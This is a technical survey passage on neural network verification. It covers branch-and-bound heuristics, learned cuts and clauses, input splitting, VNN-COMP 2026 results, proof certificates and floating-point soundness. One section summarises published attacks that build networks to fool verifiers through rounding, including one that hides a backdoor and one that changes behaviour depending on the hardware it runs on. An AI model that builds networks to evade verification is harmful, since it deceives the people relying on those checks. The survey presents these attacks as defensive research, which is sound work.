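Looking ahead helped more on some sets of queries than on others. On NAP, a set of 235 queries, it raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. On NN4Sys, which contains networks used in computer systems, it made no difference with BaBSR but raised the number solved with Marabou's own rule from 82 to 94. On four MNIST networks, the change ranged from three fewer queries solved to 11 more, out of 500. The extra computation saves time mainly on hard queries. The solving time for one hard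 query fell from 538 seconds to 66, while the time for an easy one rose from 0.22 seconds to 2.48.

α,β-CROWN already used FSB, so it had less to gain. Looking ahead solved at most one more query per benchmark, although it made proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average.

Li and colleagues choose which unit to split by looking at where the bound failed. At the root of the running example's tree, the bound x1 + 2 is largest along the whole edge x1 = 1. Suppose the verifier picks the corner (1, −1), where s1 = 0 and s2 = 2. The upper side of unit 1's triangle allows z1 = 1, although the real unit outputs 0. Unit 2's triangle allows only the correct value, 2. The verifier therefore splits unit 1, because it causes all of the error at this corner.

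The full score multiplies this error by the size of the unit's coefficient in the bound. It ignores errors from the lower side of the relaxation because the verifier can reduce those by adjusting the slope α. The width of a unit's range would be a poor substitute for the score. In an example from the paper, a unit with range [−2, 18] has an error of 1 at s = 8, while a unit with range [−4, 4] has an error of 2 at s = 0.

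Li and colleagues added their rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table shows the average number of branches per query, with the average time in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | New rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
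| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 saved less than three seconds per query. On the wide network, the new rule did at least as well as BaBSR on 83% of queries, but its average was 58% higher. A few very hard queries dominate these averages, and the median was four branches with the new rule and five with BaBSR. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest average time on three, so trying out the splits still seems worthwhile.

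### Cuts from closed branches

When the search closes a partial pattern, it has proved that no violation has that combination of states. This holds throughout the tree, including parts where the search has not yet split those units. The search can add this fact to other subproblems as an extra constraint, called a cut.

α,β-CROWN obtains such cuts with a method from 2024 called BICCOS. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, give their form. Let δ be each unit's 0/1 variable from the big-M encoding, relaxed to the range [0, 1]. Take the units that the closed pattern fixes. The sum of δ over the active ones, minus the sum over the inactive ones, must be at most the number of active ones minus 1. Among whole-number choices for these units, this excludes exactly the closed combination.

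Suppose the search in the running example happened to close the pattern with both units active first. The cut is

δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1.

The big-M encoding also contains z1 ≤ 2δ1 and z2 ≤ 2δ2, which combine with the cut to give y ≤ 2(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2. A violation needs y > 2.5, so the cut rules out the other three patterns too and settles the query without further splits. The cut applies only to violations, because many inputs activate both units but none of them violates the property.

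Bound propagation can't use constraints like this directly, since they may involve units from several layers. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, extends β-CROWN by giving each cut its own non-negative multiplier and adding the weighted cut to the bound.

### Finding the splits that mattered

A cut or clause excludes more patterns if it mentions fewer units. The path to a closed branch may contain dozens of splits, many of which did not contribute to the contradiction. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) identify the splits that did contribute. Their tool combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false logic.

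Suppose the search splits unit 2 first and then closes the branch in which unit 2 is active and unit 1 is inactive. In that branch, z1 = 0 and z2 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2. The bound z2 ≤ 2 holds on the whole square, so the proof depends only on unit 1 being inactive. The tool can therefore record the clause "unit 1 is active" instead of "unit 1 is active or unit 2 is inactive". When the search moves to the branch with unit 2 inactive, the clause immediately fixes unit 1 as active.

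When a branch has no solution, the LP solver can return a weighted sum of the branch's constraints that is a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. If a split contributes nothing to the sum, the learned clause can leave it out. The sum may also use bounds that the verifier derived earlier in the search, and PICID traces each of these back to the splits it depended on. NeuralSAT also learns clauses from conflicts, as SAT solvers have long done.

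Davis and Wu collect such facts before branches fail. They fix each unstable unit in turn, first as active and then as inactive, and quickly compute bounds each time. In the running example, fixing either unit 1 or unit 2 as inactive gives y ≤ 2, so any violation must have both units active. But with both active, y = 2x1 ≤ 2, which rules out a violation without building a search tree.

In larger networks, most tests are less decisive, but they may show that one unit's state forces another's. If a cut contains both states, the solver can then drop the forced one from the cut. With these techniques, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more properties.

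The earlier paper by Davis and colleagues used a similar idea, but only in Marabou. If a unit is inactive in both branches of a trial split, it is inactive everywhere. Davis and Wu prove that this conclusion is sound as long as the bounds in each branch are. Davis and colleagues had considered it unsound in α,β-CROWN because its bounds can get looser after a split, but a looser bound is still valid.

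### Reusing clauses in the next query

Verifiers often receive a series of similar queries about one network, for example to find the largest radius around an input within which the label stays the same. Normally the verifier starts each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clauses learned in earlier queries.

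Reusing learned clauses in a new query is sound if the new input set and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones. In the running example, clauses learned for y ≥ 2.5 on the whole square also hold for y ≥ 2.6, or for y ≥ 2.5 on a smaller square. They don't hold for y ≥ 1.5, because the clause that excludes both units being active would rule out the solution (1, 0), where y = 2.

A search for the safe radius tries larger and smaller values in turn, so for each query the solver can reuse the clauses from all earlier queries with a larger radius. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this in Marabou on 1,000 MNIST images. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of images for which Marabou found the radius within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. Marabou recorded about 107 clauses per image, but these closed a branch or fixed a unit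 only about eight times, so the few useful clauses must have saved a good deal of work.

Another task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a classifier's answer. Clauses were available for only 70 of the 1,000 traffic-sign images, and reusing them reduced the average size of the set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can divide the input box into smaller boxes instead of fixing units. Each smaller box narrows the ranges of many pre-activations at once, so many triangles shrink and some units become stable. A common rule is to halve the widest side.

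To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, we can first halve the square at x1 = 0. The left half has a bound of 4/3, so it needs no further splitting, but the right half has a bound of 8/3, which is too high. Halving the right half at x2 = 0 gives two boxes with a bound of exactly 2.5 each, which completes the proof. This tree has three leaves, like the one with unit splits.

The two methods differ on the property y ≤ 2, which is also true. The same tree of unit splits proves it, because every leaf has a bound of 2. Halving the input ranges never proves it. However small the boxes become, one of them has a corner at (1, 1), where s2 is zero. Within that box, s2 takes both signs near the corner, so unit 2 is unstable and the triangle always allows y to be slightly more than 2. Input splitting works best when the property holds with some margin.

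Splitting inputs also works best when there are few of them. An ACAS Xu network has five, so a few dozen cuts can make every side of the input box much shorter. Halving the range of one pixel in a 784-pixel image barely changes anything. Li and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their experiments because their method is meant for problems where splitting inputs is impractical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

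Elsaleh and colleagues combine input splits with learned clauses. If Marabou runs out of time on a box, it halves the box and keeps the clauses, which remain valid because both halves are narrower queries. They tested this on 491 queries that arose in training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. Marabou solved all 491, compared with 489 without the clauses. (They had excluded another 189 queries that needed no splits.)

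Sometimes a verifier can discard part of a box without splitting it. The first bound in the running example was y ≤ x1 + 2, so a violation of y ≤ 2.5 is possible only where x1 is above 0.5. On the remaining strip, both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The narrower triangles give

y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which proves the property after just two bound computations. α,β-CROWN gained a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. According to its developers, it reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half in proofs about the stability of neural controllers.

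### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
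|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which wrote most of the code. It combines several known techniques, including adjustable slopes and MILPs, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as possibly new. It finished less than 3% behind a verifier that several research groups had developed over years.

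SuperSimple never branches, so its results give some idea of how much branching contributes. It runs an adversarial attack, then bound propagation with fixed and with optimised slopes, and answers "unknown" if neither settles the query. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. Attacks evidently find most of the violations in these benchmarks, while proofs usually take more than one relaxation.

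The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of branching. Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple as participating in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN has cuts and MILPs as well as branching.

### Queries that remain too hard

The winner settled about 94% of the queries in the main track, but the competition's benchmarks are not a random sample of what people might want to verify. One benchmark came from a larger test in which Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

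Although all six networks had certified training, the share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%. The highest figure was for a wide CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The ranges overlap, so these results don't show which network is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but choosing it for that reason might only mean choosing the network that is easier to verify.

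How hard a query is also depends on how the network computes its function. Relusplitter, a method that Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen published in 2025, turns stable units into unstable ones while leaving the network's function unchanged. A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose s always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always active and outputs s. The same value can be written as

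s = 2 + max(0, s − 2) − max(0, 2 − s).

Both new units change state at s = 2, so the verifier now has two units to split where it had none. The original unit's encoding was exact, but with the new units' triangles, the relaxation allows any value from 1.5 to 2.5 at s = 2. The 2026 competition included 120 queries on networks altered by Relusplitter.

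## Checking a solver's answer: certificates and rounding errors

Anyone can check a counterexample that a verifier reports by running the network on it, but no number of test runs can confirm a report that none exists. Users then have to trust a large program that may contain bugs and that rounds the result of almost every calculation. When Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) published *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, they knew of no verifier that gave evidence for such an answer. They extended the Marabou verifier to produce a certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program check the answer without repeating the search.

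### Farkas' lemma

The certificate rests on a classic result about linear inequalities. Write each constraint of a linear program as aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ, where v is the list of variables. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of the following is true:

- Some v satisfies all the constraints.
- There are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 for which the sum of all λᵢaᵢ is zero and the sum of all λᵢbᵢ is negative.

Both can't be true. Multiplying inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them gives an inequality that follows from the originals, so any v that satisfied all the constraints would also satisfy their weighted sum. But that sum is a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The harder half of the lemma guarantees that every infeasible LP has such multipliers. An equation can have a multiplier of either sign, because it is equivalent to two opposite inequalities.

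For example, a + b ≤ 4 and a + b ≥ 5 can't both hold. The second constraint is the same as −a − b ≤ −5, and adding this to the first gives 0 ≤ −1.

### A certificate for the running example

Farkas' lemma applies to linear constraints, so each leaf of the search tree needs its own proof. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the tree has the same three leaves as in the previous section.

When both units are active (s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0), the equations give y = 2x1, so the query requires 2x1 ≥ 2.5. Doubling the input bound x1 ≤ 1 gives 2x1 ≤ 2. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5.

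**If only the first unit is active (s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 0)**, then y = x1 + x2. The bounds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 add up to y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

**First unit inactive (s1 ≤ 0).** Here y = z2, and the second unit can be in either state. Deriving a contradiction requires the bound z2 ≤ 2, which the query doesn't contain. The bound follows from s2 = x1 − x2 ≤ 2, because a ReLU's output can't exceed a non-negative upper bound on its pre-activation. This last step uses a property of ReLUs rather than a sum of linear constraints. Isac and colleagues call such a bound a lemma and store it with its own proof.

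Marabou uses a more compact form of the multipliers. Its constraints are equations with zero on the right, plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The certificate for a leaf of the search tree is a vector with one number per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number, adds the results, and computes the largest value the sum's left-hand side can take within the bounds, using the upper bound for variables with positive coefficients and the lower bound for those with negative ones. If this value is below zero, the left-hand side can't equal zero, so the constraints have no solution.

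The equations of the running example are

1. x1 + x2 − s1 = 0
2. x1 − x2 − s2 = 0
3. z1 + z2 − y = 0
4. s1 − z1 = 0, if the first unit is active
5. s2 − z2 = 0, if the second unit is active

and the three leaves have these vectors:

| Leaf | Vector | Sum of the equations | Largest value of the left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 inactive | (0, 0, 1) | z1 + z2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
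| both active | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| unit 1 active, unit 2 inactive | (1, 0, 1, 1) | x1 + x2 + z2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The certificate consists of the case tree, one vector per leaf, and the lemma z2 ≤ 2. The checker must also confirm that each split covers both states of a ReLU. Without this check, a certificate missing one of the three leaves would pass.

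### Recording the proof during the search

A solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times in one run, and most of the new bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Storing a proof for each would waste a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues keep just two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the bound directly from the bounds in the query and the splits.

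In the last leaf of the table, the solver might proceed as follows:

1. Equation 1 gives s1 ≤ 2, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. Equation 4 gives z1 ≤ 2. Adding this equation to the previous vector gives (1, 0, 0, 1).
3. Equation 3 and the split's bound z2 ≤ 0 give y ≤ 2, with the vector (1, 0, 1, 1).

The bound y ≤ 2 contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the solver closes the leaf and copies the vector into the certificate. These vectors take memory proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, no matter how many bounds the solver tightens, and lemmas take additional memory.

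A certificate of infeasibility can be very large, because it has at least one entry for every leaf of the search tree, whereas a counterexample is always short. If every infeasible query had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, and whether they are equal is a major open problem in complexity theory.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 queries as infeasible. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. The 5.7% may be an underestimate, since they had to switch off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet record proofs. The preprocessing stage couldn't record them either, but it still ran before the proof began, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

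The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The paper doesn't give file sizes. An ACAS Xu network has 305 weighted sums, so writing out a full vector for each leaf would take about four million numbers per query, not counting the lemmas.

The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one infeasible in less than 20 seconds. Marabou had correctly reported these leaves as infeasible, but some of its vectors were wrong, probably because of rounding.

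A slightly wrong vector often does no harm. Suppose rounding changed the vector for the leaf with both units active to (1, 0.999, 1, 1, 1). The sum of the equations would be

1.999x1 + 0.001x2 + 0.001s2 − y = 0,

and its left-hand side would be at most 1.999 + 0.001 + 0.002 − 2.5 = −0.498. This is still negative, so the proof is valid. For the query y ≥ 2.001, which is also infeasible, the same vector would give +0.001 and the checker would reject it. Certificates are therefore most fragile when a property holds by a small margin.

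### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's original proof checker was a C++ program that also used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replace it with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that computes with arbitrary precision. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so such a checker can add up Marabou's vectors without further rounding.

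The team also proved in Imandra that the checker's central step is sound, meaning that if it accepts a vector, the constraints have no solution. The proof needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma. It doesn't need the harder half, which guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the constraints have no solution, because the checker is given the vector.

The proof covers only the core of the program. Desmartin and colleagues proved some facts about the rest, including whether the splits cover every case, but left full certification to future work. They also report that the more reliable checker scales less well than the original.

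### Making certificates smaller

Much of a certificate can consist of lemmas that no leaf uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that removes these lemmas as soon as the solver closes a leaf. The algorithm adds up the equations, weighted by the leaf's vector, and finds which bounds the sum relies on. If a lemma supplied one of these bounds, the algorithm keeps the lemma and checks its proof in the same way. To avoid circular reasoning, a lemma may depend only on earlier ones.

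In the running example, the solver might have stored both z1 ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 2. The certificate needs z2 ≤ 2 for the first leaf, but it can leave out z1 ≤ 2 because the split sets z1 to zero in the first leaf and z1 cancels out in the other two.

A second step looks for lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. The best version of the method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

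These certificates come from the simplex method, which most of the leading verifiers don't use for their main search. But bound propagation also computes Farkas multipliers. With the first unit inactive, it gave the bound y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This is the sum of the upper side of the second unit's triangle, with multiplier 1, and the input bounds x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/2 each. A verifier could store these multipliers for each leaf.

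Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer take another approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Their format records the tree of activation patterns, and the checker itself must prove that each leaf is infeasible. Different branch-and-bound verifiers can produce such a tree, however they compute bounds. The certificate is smaller, but the checker has to do more than add up equations.

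### Rounding inside the solver

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which store about 16 decimal digits in the 64-bit format and about 7 in the 32-bit format. Because of this limited precision, these solvers accept small violations of each constraint, often up to about 10^−6.

MILP solvers also accept values of δ that are only close to 0 or 1. If a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0, the big-M constraint z ≤ uδ lets a supposedly inactive unit output up to 0.00001u. With u = 2 this hardly matters, but with u = 10,000 the unit could output 0.1. This is another reason to compute tight bounds.

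Running the network on a spurious counterexample exposes the error, so rounding is more dangerous when it excludes a real violation and produces a false proof. This can happen if a verifier rounds an upper bound down, or if a solver treats a small coefficient as zero and wrongly reports that the constraints are contradictory.

One defence against rounding errors is to check a certificate in exact arithmetic. Another is outward rounding, which rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down so that the computed range contains the true one. In their entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for the tool on a CPU but not in its GPU mode.

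Running the network on sample inputs can also expose wrong bounds, though it can't prove that the bounds are right. ACT, another 2026 entrant, checks that the values from such runs lie within the bounds it has computed. If a verifier claimed z1 ≤ 0.5 on the square, the input (1, 1) would expose the mistake, because z1 = 2 there.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a flawless proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. The running example shows how the two can differ. With real numbers, y never exceeds 2 on the square. Take the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.25 × 2^−24, which is about 7.5 × 10^−8. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to the nearest available number gives

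- s1 = 1 + 2^−23 (the exact sum is 1 + 0.625 × 2^−23)
- s2 = 1 − 2^−24 (the exact difference is 1 − 1.25 × 2^−24)

Both units are active, and their outputs add up to 2 + 2^−24, or about 2.00000006. If the deployed network uses 32 bits for the last addition too, the result rounds to 2 and the property y ≤ 2 holds, but with 64 bits the output stays above 2 and the property fails.

The order of operations can matter much more. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 10^8 rounds to 10^8, so (1 + 10^8) − 10^8 equals 0, while 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) equals 1. Software for graphics processors often adds numbers in a different order from software for CPUs. Someone choosing the weights could deliberately use such a sum as a hidden switch.

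Several papers have exploited these differences. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and co-authors built networks that were far less robust than a complete verifier had calculated, and used the same method to hide a backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect features of the system they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that round correctly, because a sound bound on the real-number output may not contain the deployed network's output.

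Exact certificates don't solve this problem, since they certify the real-number constraints. Some other defences help:

- **Leave a margin.** In the running example, 32-bit rounding changes y by less than 10^−6, so y ≤ 2.5 holds for the deployed network too, with almost all of its margin of 0.5 to spare. In a large network, the rounding error itself needs a proven bound.
- **Perturb the weights slightly.** Zombori and co-authors found that this defeats their attack, which depends on exact constants, but they expected other attacks to be possible.
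- **Model the actual computation.** A verifier can include every rounding step, but this makes the problem much harder, and the proof then applies only to one combination of software and hardware.

The published attacks mostly rely on networks built to deceive the verifier, or on inputs chosen very close to a decision boundary. They don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks.

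### How the 2026 competition checked answers

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the property y ≤ 2 is true on the square, but the input (1.00005, 0) gives y = 2.0001. If the rules let x1 exceed 1 by 0.0001, one tool could prove the property and another could refute it with this input.

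In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ignored any output values reported by a tool and ran the network themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output satisfied the constraints exactly, the counterexample counted as correct. If it satisfied them only within 10^−4, the tool still received full points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise another tool for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors, so a borderline case could give a different result on another system.

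Their count of incorrect results also includes missing counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one in the main track:

| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
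| SobolBox | 2 | both on image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures don't show how many false proofs there were. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a bug introduced at the last minute, which is a different fault from missing a violation. The safeNLP benchmark asks whether small sentence classifiers give the same answer throughout a box of inputs. Two tools settled all 1,080 of its queries, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 and refuted 573, which leaves 28 true properties and 89 false ones. At least 58 of its 86 errors must therefore be on false properties, but each of these could be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

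The count can also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a violation only if one of the tools produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof isn't penalised if no tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The results therefore don't show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct.

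SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, includes false properties whose counterexamples were deliberately hidden so that standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Because the designers know these counterexamples, they can tell when a verifier wrongly claims to have proved one of these properties.

The hidden counterexamples were hard to find. Of the 60 queries in the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN refuted 45 and Vibecheck refuted 39. SuperSimple, which relies on projected gradient descent, refuted none. Five tools each proved 14 properties. Vibecheck made no errors, and α,β-CROWN made one in the main track, on its own team's benchmark.

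The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers. CORA correctly proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, so its one error on this benchmark must be on a satisfiable formula. The organisers are considering using known answers to judge the tools directly in future competitions. In the longer term, they want to require a proof with every claim that no counterexample exists, so that they can check the claim even when no other tool can refute it.
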